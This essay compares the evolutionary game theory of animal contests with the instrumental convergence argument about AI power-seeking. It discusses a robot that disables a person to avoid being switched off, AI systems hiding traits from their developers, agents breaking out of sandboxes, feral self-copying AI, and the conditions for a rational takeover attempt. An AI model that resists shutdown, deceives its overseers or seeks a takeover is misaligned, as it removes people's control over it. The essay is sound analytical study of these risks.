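# Whether payoff-dependent animal aggression counts against instrumental convergence

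## Instrumental convergence and the theory of animal contests

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as survival, resources and power, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent values for their own sake. In the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), the claim supports a well-known worry that if nearly every goal gives a capable system some reason to gain power, then a system with a harmless-sounding goal may still do harm. Animals also compete for resources, and biologists have studied how for half a century. Rivals of the same species sometimes injure each other, but far more often they threaten, push or give way. Their aggression is payoff-dependent, meaning that how far they go varies with the value of the prize, what they could lose by fighting and the chance of winning. Some people see this as a reason for optimism about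 AI, because it suggests that aggression is a contingent product of evolution and circumstance. Others answer that instrumental convergence also predicts power-seeking only when it is worthwhile, so the animals' behavior is consistent with the claim.

The disagreement is hard to follow without the two theories behind it, which arose some thirty-five years apart and for unrelated reasons.

### Means that serve almost any goal

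The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot, unless its designers took special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the same paper, sets out the reasoning. The robot chooses whatever action it expects to lead to the most won games. It cannot win any more games without power, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, even if it has no fear of death. It will also seek computing power, which improves its chess, and money, which can buy chess books and tutors (Omohundro, 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*). Because the robot values only won games, it gives no weight to the people who lose the computers or the money.

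Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". In the abstract that he posted as *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defined them as tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His argument assumes an agent that behaves like the rational agent of economics, which assigns a number (a utility) to every outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. He expected machines to be like this because other kinds of agent lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money without ending up anywhere they like better, and anyone who notices can profit from it. He said that competitors in a market look for such weaknesses, as do competing species, and that natural selection removes the irrational behaviour. His argument about machines therefore drew on biology from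 the beginning. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts the same picture of a rational agent as a working assumption, but he is sceptical that the threat of sure losses would push every well-optimised agent towards it.

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances that an agent realises its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

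Bostrom gives the example of a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It places no value on its own survival or on owning anything, but it has a reason to keep running because it can't calculate digits otherwise. It also has a reason to acquire more processors and energy, because they would let it calculate more digits. The same reasons apply if the goal is to make paperclips or count grains of sand. Bostrom noted that even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips can produce these reasons, because an agent that has made them could use further resources to recheck the count, provided it had nothing better to do and rechecking had no significant downside.

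Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. He observed that most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His definition of instrumental convergence combines a claim about what is useful with an inference about what agents will probably do, and the inference can fail when the means take more from an agent than they return. This matters for comparisons with animals because the definition, unlike a built-in hunger for power, gives no reason to expect power-seeking everywhere regardless of the losses. Bostrom made the same point about resources. An agent may find that acquiring more is not worth the investment if it lacks technology that makes gathering them easy, or if it competes with others of similar power.

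Power plays little explicit part in either man's paper. As Tarsney points out, later writers introduced it, which is understandable because survival, resources, information and intelligence all increase, or at least preserve, what an agent can do. In this usage, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Several researchers, including Tarsney, have since tried to state formally how far it is a convergent goal.

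### Why restraint needed an explanation

Two red deer stags that compete for females roar at each other, walk side by side, and may then lock antlers and push. Many of these contests end without an escalated fight, meaning one that risks serious injury. The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that animals limit their aggression towards their own kind to avoid endangering the survival of the species. Leimar and McNamara (2023) write in *Game theory in biology* that such explanations, which rely on selection between groups or whole species, were widespread at the time.

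It is hard to see how restraint of that kind could last. In a species where every other male fights by the rules, a male who inherited a tendency to go straight for the flank would win contests he would otherwise have lost, mate more often, and leave more sons, who would fight as he did. The species may be worse off, but the harm falls on all its members alike, so it does not slow the spread of his descendants. Limited fighting therefore looked like an anomaly once biologists took seriously the idea that selection acts mainly on individuals. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a review in the London Review of Books of John Maynard Smith's 1982 book on the subject, said that animal contests had gone from illustrating a principle to being a paradox.

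In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) argued that a "limited war" strategy benefits the individual animal as well as the species, so it can be explained without appealing to the good of the species. Their main model was a computer simulation of contests that ran over a number of moves. At each move an animal could use conventional tactics, which injure nobody, or dangerous ones, and each of five strategies (mouse, hawk, bully, retaliator and prober-retaliator) was a simple rule for choosing between them. The argument depended on the retaliator, which starts with harmless display and escalates only if its opponent does. Contests between retaliators therefore do little harm, while an animal that attacks retaliators in earnest gets a serious fight every time and risks injury itself.

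The idea seems to have come from the Cold War. Leimar and McNamara trace it to theorists of deterrence, such as the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that the threat of retaliation could keep states from escalating to a ruinous war. Price knew that literature well and had a contract for a book on the Cold War, which he never finished. In 1968 he sent the journal *Nature* a long manuscript on antlers and combat. Maynard Smith refereed it, admired it, and took up the subject himself. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) describes the wording that Maynard Smith and Price eventually published as a compromise. Maynard Smith insisted on selection between individuals, while Price suspected that many adaptations that seem to help only the group also help the individual.

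The lasting contribution was a general test, the evolutionarily stable strategy or ESS: a way of behaving that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection. Write W(a, b) for the reproductive success of an animal that plays a against opponents that play b. A strategy x is an ESS if every alternative y meets one of two conditions:

- W(y, x) < W(x, x), so that a rare y does worse than its neighbours from the start; or
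- W(y, x) = W(x, x), but W(y, y) < W(x, y), so that y holds its own while it is rare and falls behind as soon as it begins to meet copies of itself.

Other researchers soon questioned whether the numbers in the 1973 simulation made the retaliator stable. Despite these doubts about one application of the test, biologists went on to use it for sex ratios, parental care and much else.

### The Hawk-Dove game

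*Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* dates the Hawk-Dove game to Maynard Smith's work of 1976. Many accounts credit it to the 1973 paper, an error that Leimar and McNamara correct. Grodwohl and Parker describe the game as a later simplification of the simulation, reduced to a single move. The game has become the standard model of a contest, and it shows more clearly than the original how restraint depends on what an animal stands to lose and gain by fighting.

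Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury. A dove displays, and retreats if the other escalates. An injury costs C. Both V and C measure effects on reproductive success, which plays the role that utility plays in economics. There are four payoffs:

| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | V/2 |

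When two hawks meet, each has an equal chance of gaining V or losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two doves either share the resource or settle the contest by display, so each gets V/2 on average.

Can a population of doves last? No: a single hawk among them earns V while they earn V/2. A population of hawks cannot last either if V is below C, because (V − C)/2 is then negative and a lone dove, which earns 0 by always running away, does better. The stable state has to be a mixture. Let p be the share of hawks. Averaged over the opponents it is likely to meet, each type earns:

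- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a hawk's advantage over a dove, (V − pC)/2, which is zero when p = V/C. The advantage is positive when hawks are rarer than this and negative when they are more common, so selection returns the population to V/C. The mixture may consist of some animals that always play hawk and others that always play dove, or of animals that each play hawk some of the time. If V exceeds C, the advantage is positive for every value of p, and the population ends up all hawks. Some species are known to meet this condition, and rivals in these species fight to the death.

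If V is 20 and C is 100, the stable share of hawks is 20/100, or 20%. An escalated fight needs two hawks, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of meetings escalate. If C falls to 25, perhaps because the animals have blunter weapons, and V stays the same, the share of hawks rises to 80% and the share of meetings that escalate rises to 64%. Dividing C by four therefore makes escalated fights sixteen times as common. Although injuries are milder, the animals' average payoff falls from 8 to 2. Both payoffs are below the 10 that each animal would get if all of them played dove. The model predicts a mixture of hawks and doves, rather than the all-dove population that Lorenz's explanation would predict, because what is best for everybody does not determine which strategy spreads.

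*Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* gives the payoffs for a one-move game that includes retaliators, which treat hawks as a hawk would and everyone else as a dove would. A lone hawk among retaliators averages (V − C)/2, which is −40 in the first example, against 10 for its neighbours, so it cannot spread. But without hawks, doves behave exactly like retaliators and do equally well, so retaliators fail the second ESS condition and doves can accumulate by chance. Once doves exceed C/(V + C) of the population, five-sixths with these numbers, a hawk can invade. Retaliators cannot invade the mixture of hawks and doves, because one that enters the 20:80 population averages 0, while the residents average 8. Whether deterrence holds therefore depends partly on where the population started, which the formula V/C does not take into account.

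The simple game also treats the two rivals as identical, and real rivals seldom are. Geoff Parker accepted the retaliator but argued that the harmless opening of a contest evolves as a way to find out who would win an escalated fight. Stags, for example, test each other's strength by pushing with their antlers and by roaring, since a weak stag cannot easily produce a strong one's roar. The weaker animal learns that its odds are poor and leaves, so dangerous fights are most likely between rivals too evenly matched for the opening to show which is stronger. Rivals can also differ in how much the prize is worth to them. Male speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight, where they look out for females. A cage experiment showed that a male persisted longer, and so won more often, if he had recently met females near the territory. An earlier experiment had suggested that the butterflies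 follow a rule that the present owner keeps the spot. A researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to settle there, and released the first, and the newcomer won every time. In later work, however, former owners usually won their patches back. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners in general win mostly because they are stronger or have more to gain.

Omohundro's robot weighs its options itself, whereas no stag or butterfly needs to calculate V/C. Selection has done the equivalent over many generations by removing the animals that fought too readily or gave way too soon. The parallel between the two theories is about how behaviour varies with costs and benefits, and it leaves open how the agent produces that behaviour.

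### Fighting and power-seeking

A dove in the model also wants the prize. It displays for it, and against another dove it gets half of it on average. A hawk differs in the risk it will take. In the example with C at 100, two hawks meet in 4% of contests, but a hawk meets a dove in 32%, and the hawk then takes the whole prize without a fight. Hawks get eight of every nine of their prizes this way. An observer who counted only injuries would therefore think the population almost entirely peaceful and miss most of the prizes that hawks take.

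Social rank has the same effect in real groups. Leimar and McNamara note that animals may fight while a hierarchy is forming, and that established ranks can then settle conflicts over food and mates without further fighting. The dominant animal still eats first. Maynard Smith and Price listed mates, dominance rights and desirable territory among what the winner of a contest gains. All of these are forms of power in a modest sense, because whoever holds them can do things that the loser cannot.

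Instrumental convergence is a claim about seeking such advantages, by whatever method. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that when others hold resources, a system will have reason to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", a list that includes peaceful exchange. Escalated fights may be rare because an agent wants nothing from others, because it can buy what it wants, or because its rivals always back down. A low rate of such fights is therefore weak evidence about how much an agent seeks power, and better evidence about how much it would lose from open conflict.

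Payoff-dependent aggression in animals may count against the claim that very different goals give agents reason to seek power, or it may be what we should expect if the claim is true. Applying any answer to AI also requires knowing which prizes, costs and odds an advanced system would face, since the derivation of V/C does not require them to resemble an animal's.

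## The case that conditional aggression is a reason for optimism

Optimists have drawn three arguments about AI from animal behaviour. The first is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine that never evolved has no reason to have it. The second is that powerful creatures with conflicting interests usually find better options than destroying each other. The third compares AI development to dog breeding, in which people keep the docile animals and get rid of the dangerous ones.

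Only the argument about powerful creatures needs aggression to be payoff-dependent. It relies on restraint usually being the better option, and it would fail if animals fought regardless of what they stood to lose. The other two arguments need only the premise that aggression evolved. Even if every stag fought to the death over every female, selection would still have made stags that way, and nobody has to select machines for the same trait.

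### Intelligence without the urge to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank and reproduce, which is why intelligence and the desire to dominate seem to belong together. But they argue that intelligence doesn't create that desire any more than horns do. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people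 give them.

The evidence comes from elephants and orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone. Males occasionally fight over females, but females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

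The elephants are the best evidence here because they allow a comparison within one species. Nobody supposes that males are much cleverer than females, yet males compete far harder for rank, so something other than intelligence must make the difference. But Zador and LeCun also explain that males fight because winning gets them mates. A female would presumably gain much less, since mating more often would not give her many more calves. Testosterone may be the mechanism that makes males compete, but that mechanism probably evolved because males have more to gain. The comparison therefore shows that intelligence alone does not produce dominance-seeking. It doesn't show whether an intelligent agent without hormones would deliberately seek dominance if it had a lot to gain. Animals can't settle this, because any animal that can plan also has evolved drives.

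LeCun has kept to his view. He told the Financial Times, in an interview that CoinGeek quotes, that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". He made the same case in a social media post, which The Decoder covers in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, while orangutans lack one because they are not a social species. The 2019 article was more careful, since it mentioned that male orangutans fight.

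He is optimistic even though he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, as he told James Manyika in an interview for *Learning Abstractions* (2026). His optimism rests partly on engineering, and the elephant example has no bearing on that part of his case. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, he favours systems that pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and compares the risk with that of flying.

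In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. As Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun says such agents are "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them. If he is right, the agents had no urge to dominate but still broke into another company's systems in the course of their work, so the absence of such an urge is less reassuring than it sounds.

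In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures from those of programs. He describes an animal's goals as drives that persist in every situation and go with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, and a program's goals as narrow targets that apply only in a particular context. In an essay for Human Progress, he observes that no chess engine resists being switched off just as it is about to deliver mate. Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would resist, but that robot chooses actions in the world so as to win as many games as possible, whereas a chess engine only chooses moves within a game. Boudry replies that designers should give even advanced systems goals that apply only while they are running and that new instructions always override. This is sensible advice, but developers may not follow it, and those who try may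 not succeed.

Boudry also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without turning into a ruthless conquistador. In a footnote, however, he concedes that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals in life. Those are two of the five convergent values on Bostrom's list. An agent can evidently have both without much desire for conquest, so we can't use evidence about conquest to judge whether an AI would resist being switched off.

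### Why powerful creatures leave each other alone

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, concedes much of what LeCun denies. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It supposes that people do build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with very broad abilities, that its goals conflict with theirs, and that it seeks power. He argues that even then it would probably not try to subjugate or eradicate humanity. His argument has three premises:

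1. Powerful agents with conflicting goals mostly settle into a state in which they benefit each other, avoid each other or take no notice of each other.
2. They do so because destroying or subjugating a rival usually costs more than the alternatives.
3. Nothing about AGI gives us reason to expect a different pattern.

Brennan-Marquez's examples are mostly animals. Geladas, a kind of monkey, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help them find rodents. People could wipe out bees but have strong reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. He imagines bees in 10,000 BC writing worried papers about the rise of *Homo sapiens*, and thinks they would have been right to see some danger but would have overestimated it. People and jellyfish occasionally harm each other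 but mostly keep apart, and people ignore plankton.

The share of peaceful outcomes depends on which species one counts. Brennan-Marquez points out that people avoid or ignore vastly more ocean species than all the mammal species they have ever dealt with. But people and plankton have little to fight over, and plankton do not have power or goals in the sense that his premise requires. Counting more plankton species raises the share of peaceful pairs but adds no evidence about powerful rivals. A high share also does not rule out disaster. If a species lives among 1,000 others, one of them can wipe it out even though 99.9% of its relationships are harmless.

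A better comparison would be cases where one party becomes far more capable than the other and both need the same land or food. Human expansion is the obvious example. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) puts humans and their livestock at more than 96% of total mammal mass and notes that the fate of many wild species now depends on human decisions. Both authors are optimists about AI, so they have no motive to exaggerate.

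Brennan-Marquez could answer that this comparison is too narrow because it relies only on humans, who need farmland and often want meat, while an AI needs neither. He accepts that AGI might resemble the owl in Bostrom's story about sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. He asks only how likely that is compared with the alternatives. This is a fair question, but it undercuts his conclusion that subjugation or eradication is "highly unlikely". If nobody knows which animals AGI would resemble, we can't work out that probability by counting peaceful pairs.

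A survey of living species also leaves out those that died out. Suppose that 100 pairs of species come into conflict and that in 30 of them one species dies out. A later survey will find only the 70 pairs that still coexist. The same problem affects Boudry's argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. A parasite that depended on one host species and killed it off would have died out too, so it would not be among today's parasites. Boudry mentions one exception in a footnote, which is that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction towards the end of the last ice age.

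This objection can be overstated. Biologists can recover some of the missing cases from fossils, and many species died out for reasons unrelated to a stronger rival. Many of the surviving pairs have also lived side by side for a very long time, so their coexistence is real and needs explaining. But it is poor evidence about what happened when they first met, and people and AGI would be meeting for the first time. Boudry instead argues that the ice-age animals were large and dumb and faced a uniquely intelligent species, whereas dangerous AIs would have to compete with docile ones that people had bred. He may be right, but then the protection comes from having trustworthy AIs of comparable ability, and we can't learn from parasites and predators whether people will have them.

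Even where both sides benefit, the weaker one may lose control of its life. Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AGI that found people useful might "farm" them in some sense, and he asks whether domestication has been a catastrophe for Bengal cats. Perhaps it hasn't, but the cats' owners decide where they live and whether they breed. If an AI controlled people in that way against their will, it would have carried out a takeover, however well it looked after them. His best counterexample is the geladas and wolves, since neither side controls the other, but he describes the difference in power between them as relatively small. His example of a large difference is people and bees, which people keep in hives.

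Indifference does not protect the weaker party when the stronger one wants the place where it lives. Farmers can clear a forest, for example, without any hostility toward the animals in it. Brennan-Marquez admits that indifference can be harmful, writing that people have been indifferent to many rainforest plants and animals, and that these are "considerably worse off for it".

His reply is that the outcome depends on the AGI's goals. If it wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere, humanity might be doomed, but if it wanted to make art or "exhaustively master the game of Go", people might hardly notice. Go is a poor example. Omohundro's chess robot wanted more computers in order to play better, and Go has far too many positions for any computer to work through, so an AGI that set out to master it exhaustively could always use more hardware. A stronger reply would be that the AGI might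 find all it needs elsewhere, or might want so little that it never competes with people. People leave most plankton alone for roughly the same reasons. But instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that an AGI would want so little.

The premise about costs is the soundest of the three. Victims adapt and retaliate, so the costs of an attack generally rise the longer it goes on, and even a much weaker group can do serious damage when it is desperate. Brennan-Marquez says that criminal gangs and large companies therefore tend to look for new markets, or divide up the old ones, instead of trying to destroy each other. This agrees with the Hawk-Dove game, in which escalation becomes rarer as C rises relative to V. He adds that the costs stop rising once the destruction is complete. An attacker that could finish quickly would therefore escape most of the retaliation. Avoidance also works only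 when there is somewhere else to go. Swimmers can get out of the water when they see jellyfish, but rivals who both depend on the same valley have no such option.

He grants that an AGI's needs and history would be unlike an animal's. But he thinks it would still decide what to do by comparing the effort and risk of its options, and that greater ability would make it easier to avoid people as well as to eliminate them. On this version of the argument, the animals illustrate a general principle about weighing effort and risk, and the probability of a takeover depends on the effort and risk that an AGI would actually face.

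### Breeding for docility

The comparison with dogs began as a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three, so the most selfish and power-hungry would spread.

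Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them or prevent it from breeding. The conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting, so we can't infer from them whether selection will favour aggression. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they consider AI domesticated by that standard. Companies decide which systems to develop, release and abandon. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

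A small change to the Hawk-Dove game shows how breeding could work. Suppose that a breeder watches the contests and penalises hawks. Let d be the chance that the breeder catches a given hawk, and K the reproductive success that the hawk then loses. Without the breeder, a hawk's advantage over a dove was (V − pC)/2. It is now:

(V − pC)/2 − dK

If dK is greater than V/2, this is negative even when hawks are rare. Hawks die out, and the all-dove population, which could not last in the wild, becomes stable. With V at 20 and K at 100, the breeder needs to catch more than 10% of hawks for this to happen. If the breeder catches only 5% and C is 100, hawks settle at 10% of the population, compared with 20% without a breeder. In this model, aggression responds to payoffs over generations because the breeder changes which animals reproduce. Individuals don't have to compare payoffs, and a dog bred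 this way might stay gentle even when biting would benefit it.

The result depends heavily on d, and an AI that understood how its developers were selecting it might hide the traits they were looking for. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already to want to do so, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This counts against Hendrycks, whose theory needs selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and acting against it. Their argument does not rule out an AI that deceives people for some other goal, and they do not claim that it does. They describe instrumental convergence as outside their paper's scope.

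Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), doubt that domestication offers much reassurance. They argue that animal breeders select for features such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether people can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted by Boudry). In the model, making AI more intelligent may lower d. Boudry replies that chess computers have been getting stronger for decades and are no harder to control. This shows that skill at one task can grow without any loss of control, but it is weaker evidence about systems that act in the world at large, because getting better at chess does not teach an engine anything about its developers.

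Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge of an open-weights model, because its trained parameters are public and anyone can copy and modify it. Boudry replies that this was normal in domestication. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog rather than a single dangerous one. Some users will select AI for attacking others, and Boudry grants that this could do harm, but he blames the users' intentions rather than blind evolution. He and Friederich had already warned that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could do the same with AI.

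Boudry and Friederich address the worry that commercial pressure could still favour selfish systems by comparing AI with aviation. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because a bad accident can ruin a company. But airline passengers are choosing a flight that could kill them, whereas an AI takeover would harm everyone, including people who never bought the product. AI safety would therefore have to depend more on regulation than airline safety does.

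Developers also understand little of what happens inside their systems. The two authors reply that breeders got results for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. The potatoes show that a trait nobody selected for can turn up in a domesticated line.

The comparison is least reassuring if AI systems escape and start copying themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that systems competing in this way could become a grave danger. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, through accident or malice. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to eradicate them would favour the hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest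 like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AIs hunting the feral ones. A reader who commented on his essay added in support that feral dogs are much less hostile to people than wolves are, because they descend from animals that people bred. But that inheritance can fade over generations, and software can copy itself far faster than dogs can breed.

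## The case that instrumental convergence already predicts restraint

People who worry about an AI takeover can accept that animals mostly fight when they stand to gain more than they lose. They reply that instrumental convergence never predicted anything else, so an agent that holds back when it would lose too much is no evidence against it. This is correct about the definition, but less accurate about the arguments built on it, in many of which the possible losses hardly appear.

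### The coffee robot

LeCun shared his and Zador's article on Facebook in 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments, which the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun with a small mathematical model. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to arrive at this plan.

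If a delivered coffee is worth 1, no coffee is worth 0, and the person switches the robot off with probability q, the robot gets 1 − q on average by leaving the person alone and 1 by pressing the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever q is above zero, but this model assumes that pressing has no downside. If pressing brings a chance r that other people stop the robot before it delivers, pressing is worth 1 − r, and the robot should do it only if r is smaller than q. With q at 1% and r at 5%, the robot does better to leave the person alone.

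Zador made much the same objection in words. He said that a robot that isn't omnipotent would take a considerable risk by killing people, who might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to keep itself running, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that his claim was about the model as he had defined it, so changing the model did not refute him. He also objected to the force field, because a robot that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Russell has the stronger argument here. The force field hurts nobody, but it takes away people's control over the robot, so putting it up is a form of power-seeking. Zador gave good reasons to think that killing is rarely the best plan, but they don't show how often the best plan involves gaining power in some other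 way.

LeCun argued that these reasons for self-preservation are temporary and weak. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he said, it no longer has a reason to protect itself and anyone can turn it off. Instrumental convergence implies the same about a goal that the agent regards as finished, although in Bostrom's paperclip example an agent might keep checking that it has met its goal. LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior" than built-in objectives, and offered orangutans as evidence. But an animal that lives mostly alone gains little from dominating others, so we would expect it to show little dominance however strongly it responded to instrumental reasons. A means is worth as much to an agent as the difference it makes to the goal. In Russell's model that difference is q, which may be tiny, and the robot still acts on it because it has no reason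 not to.

Dominance is usually a means for animals too, since high rank brings food and mates. An animal with an evolved urge to dominate doesn't have to work this out. An agent with no evolutionary history would lack that evolved urge, but if it can plan, it could still seek dominance after working out that it is useful.

LeCun mainly argued that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. Russell pointed out that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had set its platform to maximise clicks, found that this was the wrong objective, and had to change it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can give machines the right objectives. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

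### Three claims about power

The argument about restraint is easier to follow if we separate three claims that often travel together:

1. Power is useful for most final goals.
2. Most agents have some reason to seek power.
3. Most agents will seek power, all things considered.

A stag that walks away from a stronger rival had a reason to fight, since winning the females would have been useful to him, but the risk of injury outweighed it. His retreat is consistent with power being useful and with his having a reason to seek it. It conflicts only with the claim that agents will seek power all things considered, and only partly, since he may look for females elsewhere or come back when he is heavier.

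The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail. He also argues that the common remark that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain resources is ambiguous. It can mean that having the resources would help, which is easy to establish, or that pursuing them would be rational, which must be true for a prediction of disaster to follow. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of defending an easy claim and then relying on a harder one.

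In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) also asks how far agents will pursue the things that would help with most goals. He calls the claim that such things exist Goal Realization, and the claim that many agents will probably pursue them Goal Pursuit. An argument for existential risk needs the stronger claim that many agents will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people seek some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad himself has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

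One of the first formal treatments of power-seeking by AI, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, guarantees it only when the agent's gain outweighs its possible loss. Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to produce as much value as it can. One theorem covers an agent that cares about a region, but only up to an amount c. If the agent can get back at least the resources it spends there, and can use the surplus to gain more than c elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the gain is below c, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

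Benson-Tilsen and Soares also considered an AI with no preferences about people at all. They wrote that anyone who expects it to leave humanity alone must argue that it would lose more by taking our resources than it would gain. Their theory therefore included such losses, but they left it to the optimist to show that the losses would be large. Thorstad replies that nobody doubts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, just as he grinds up coffee beans every morning. He adds that the designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, in which case it would move resources into that region. This criticism is fair, because the theorem assumes the agent's values and so cannot show which values a real AI would have.

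### When a takeover attempt would be rational

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks what would make it rational for an AI to attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. If its goal is to fetch coffee within the next five minutes, a takeover that needs longer won't help. Finally, it must prefer its favourite takeover plan to the "best benign alternative", Carlsmith's term for the option it values most that doesn't involve takeover.

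He names five factors that determine this preference. The table lists each factor with a symbol and the closest quantity in the Hawk-Dove game, for an animal deciding whether to fight a hawk.

| Factor | What it measures | Symbol | Against a hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | How much the AI values the world after a successful takeover | S | V |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it must do in order to succeed | I | None |
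| Success probability | Its own estimate of its chances | p | 1/2 |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How it values an attempt that fails (a strong aversion makes F low) | F | −C |
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much it values the best benign alternative | B | 0, from retreating |

Carlsmith describes the factors in words and a diagram, without a formula. The following inequality is a reconstruction, which treats all five as numbers on the AI's own scale of value. The AI attempts a takeover if

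p(S − I) + (1 − p)F > B

As long as success is worth more to the AI than failure after subtracting the inhibitions, this is the same as

p > (B − F)/(S − I − F)

Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and the best benign alternative 0.6. Without inhibitions, the AI attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.6. If failure is worth −1, perhaps because people would destroy something the AI cares about, the chance has to exceed 1.6/2, or 0.8. Inhibitions also raise the required chance. With failure back at 0 and an inhibition of 0.2, the AI needs a chance above 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With an inhibition of 0.4 or more, it won't make the attempt even if success is certain.

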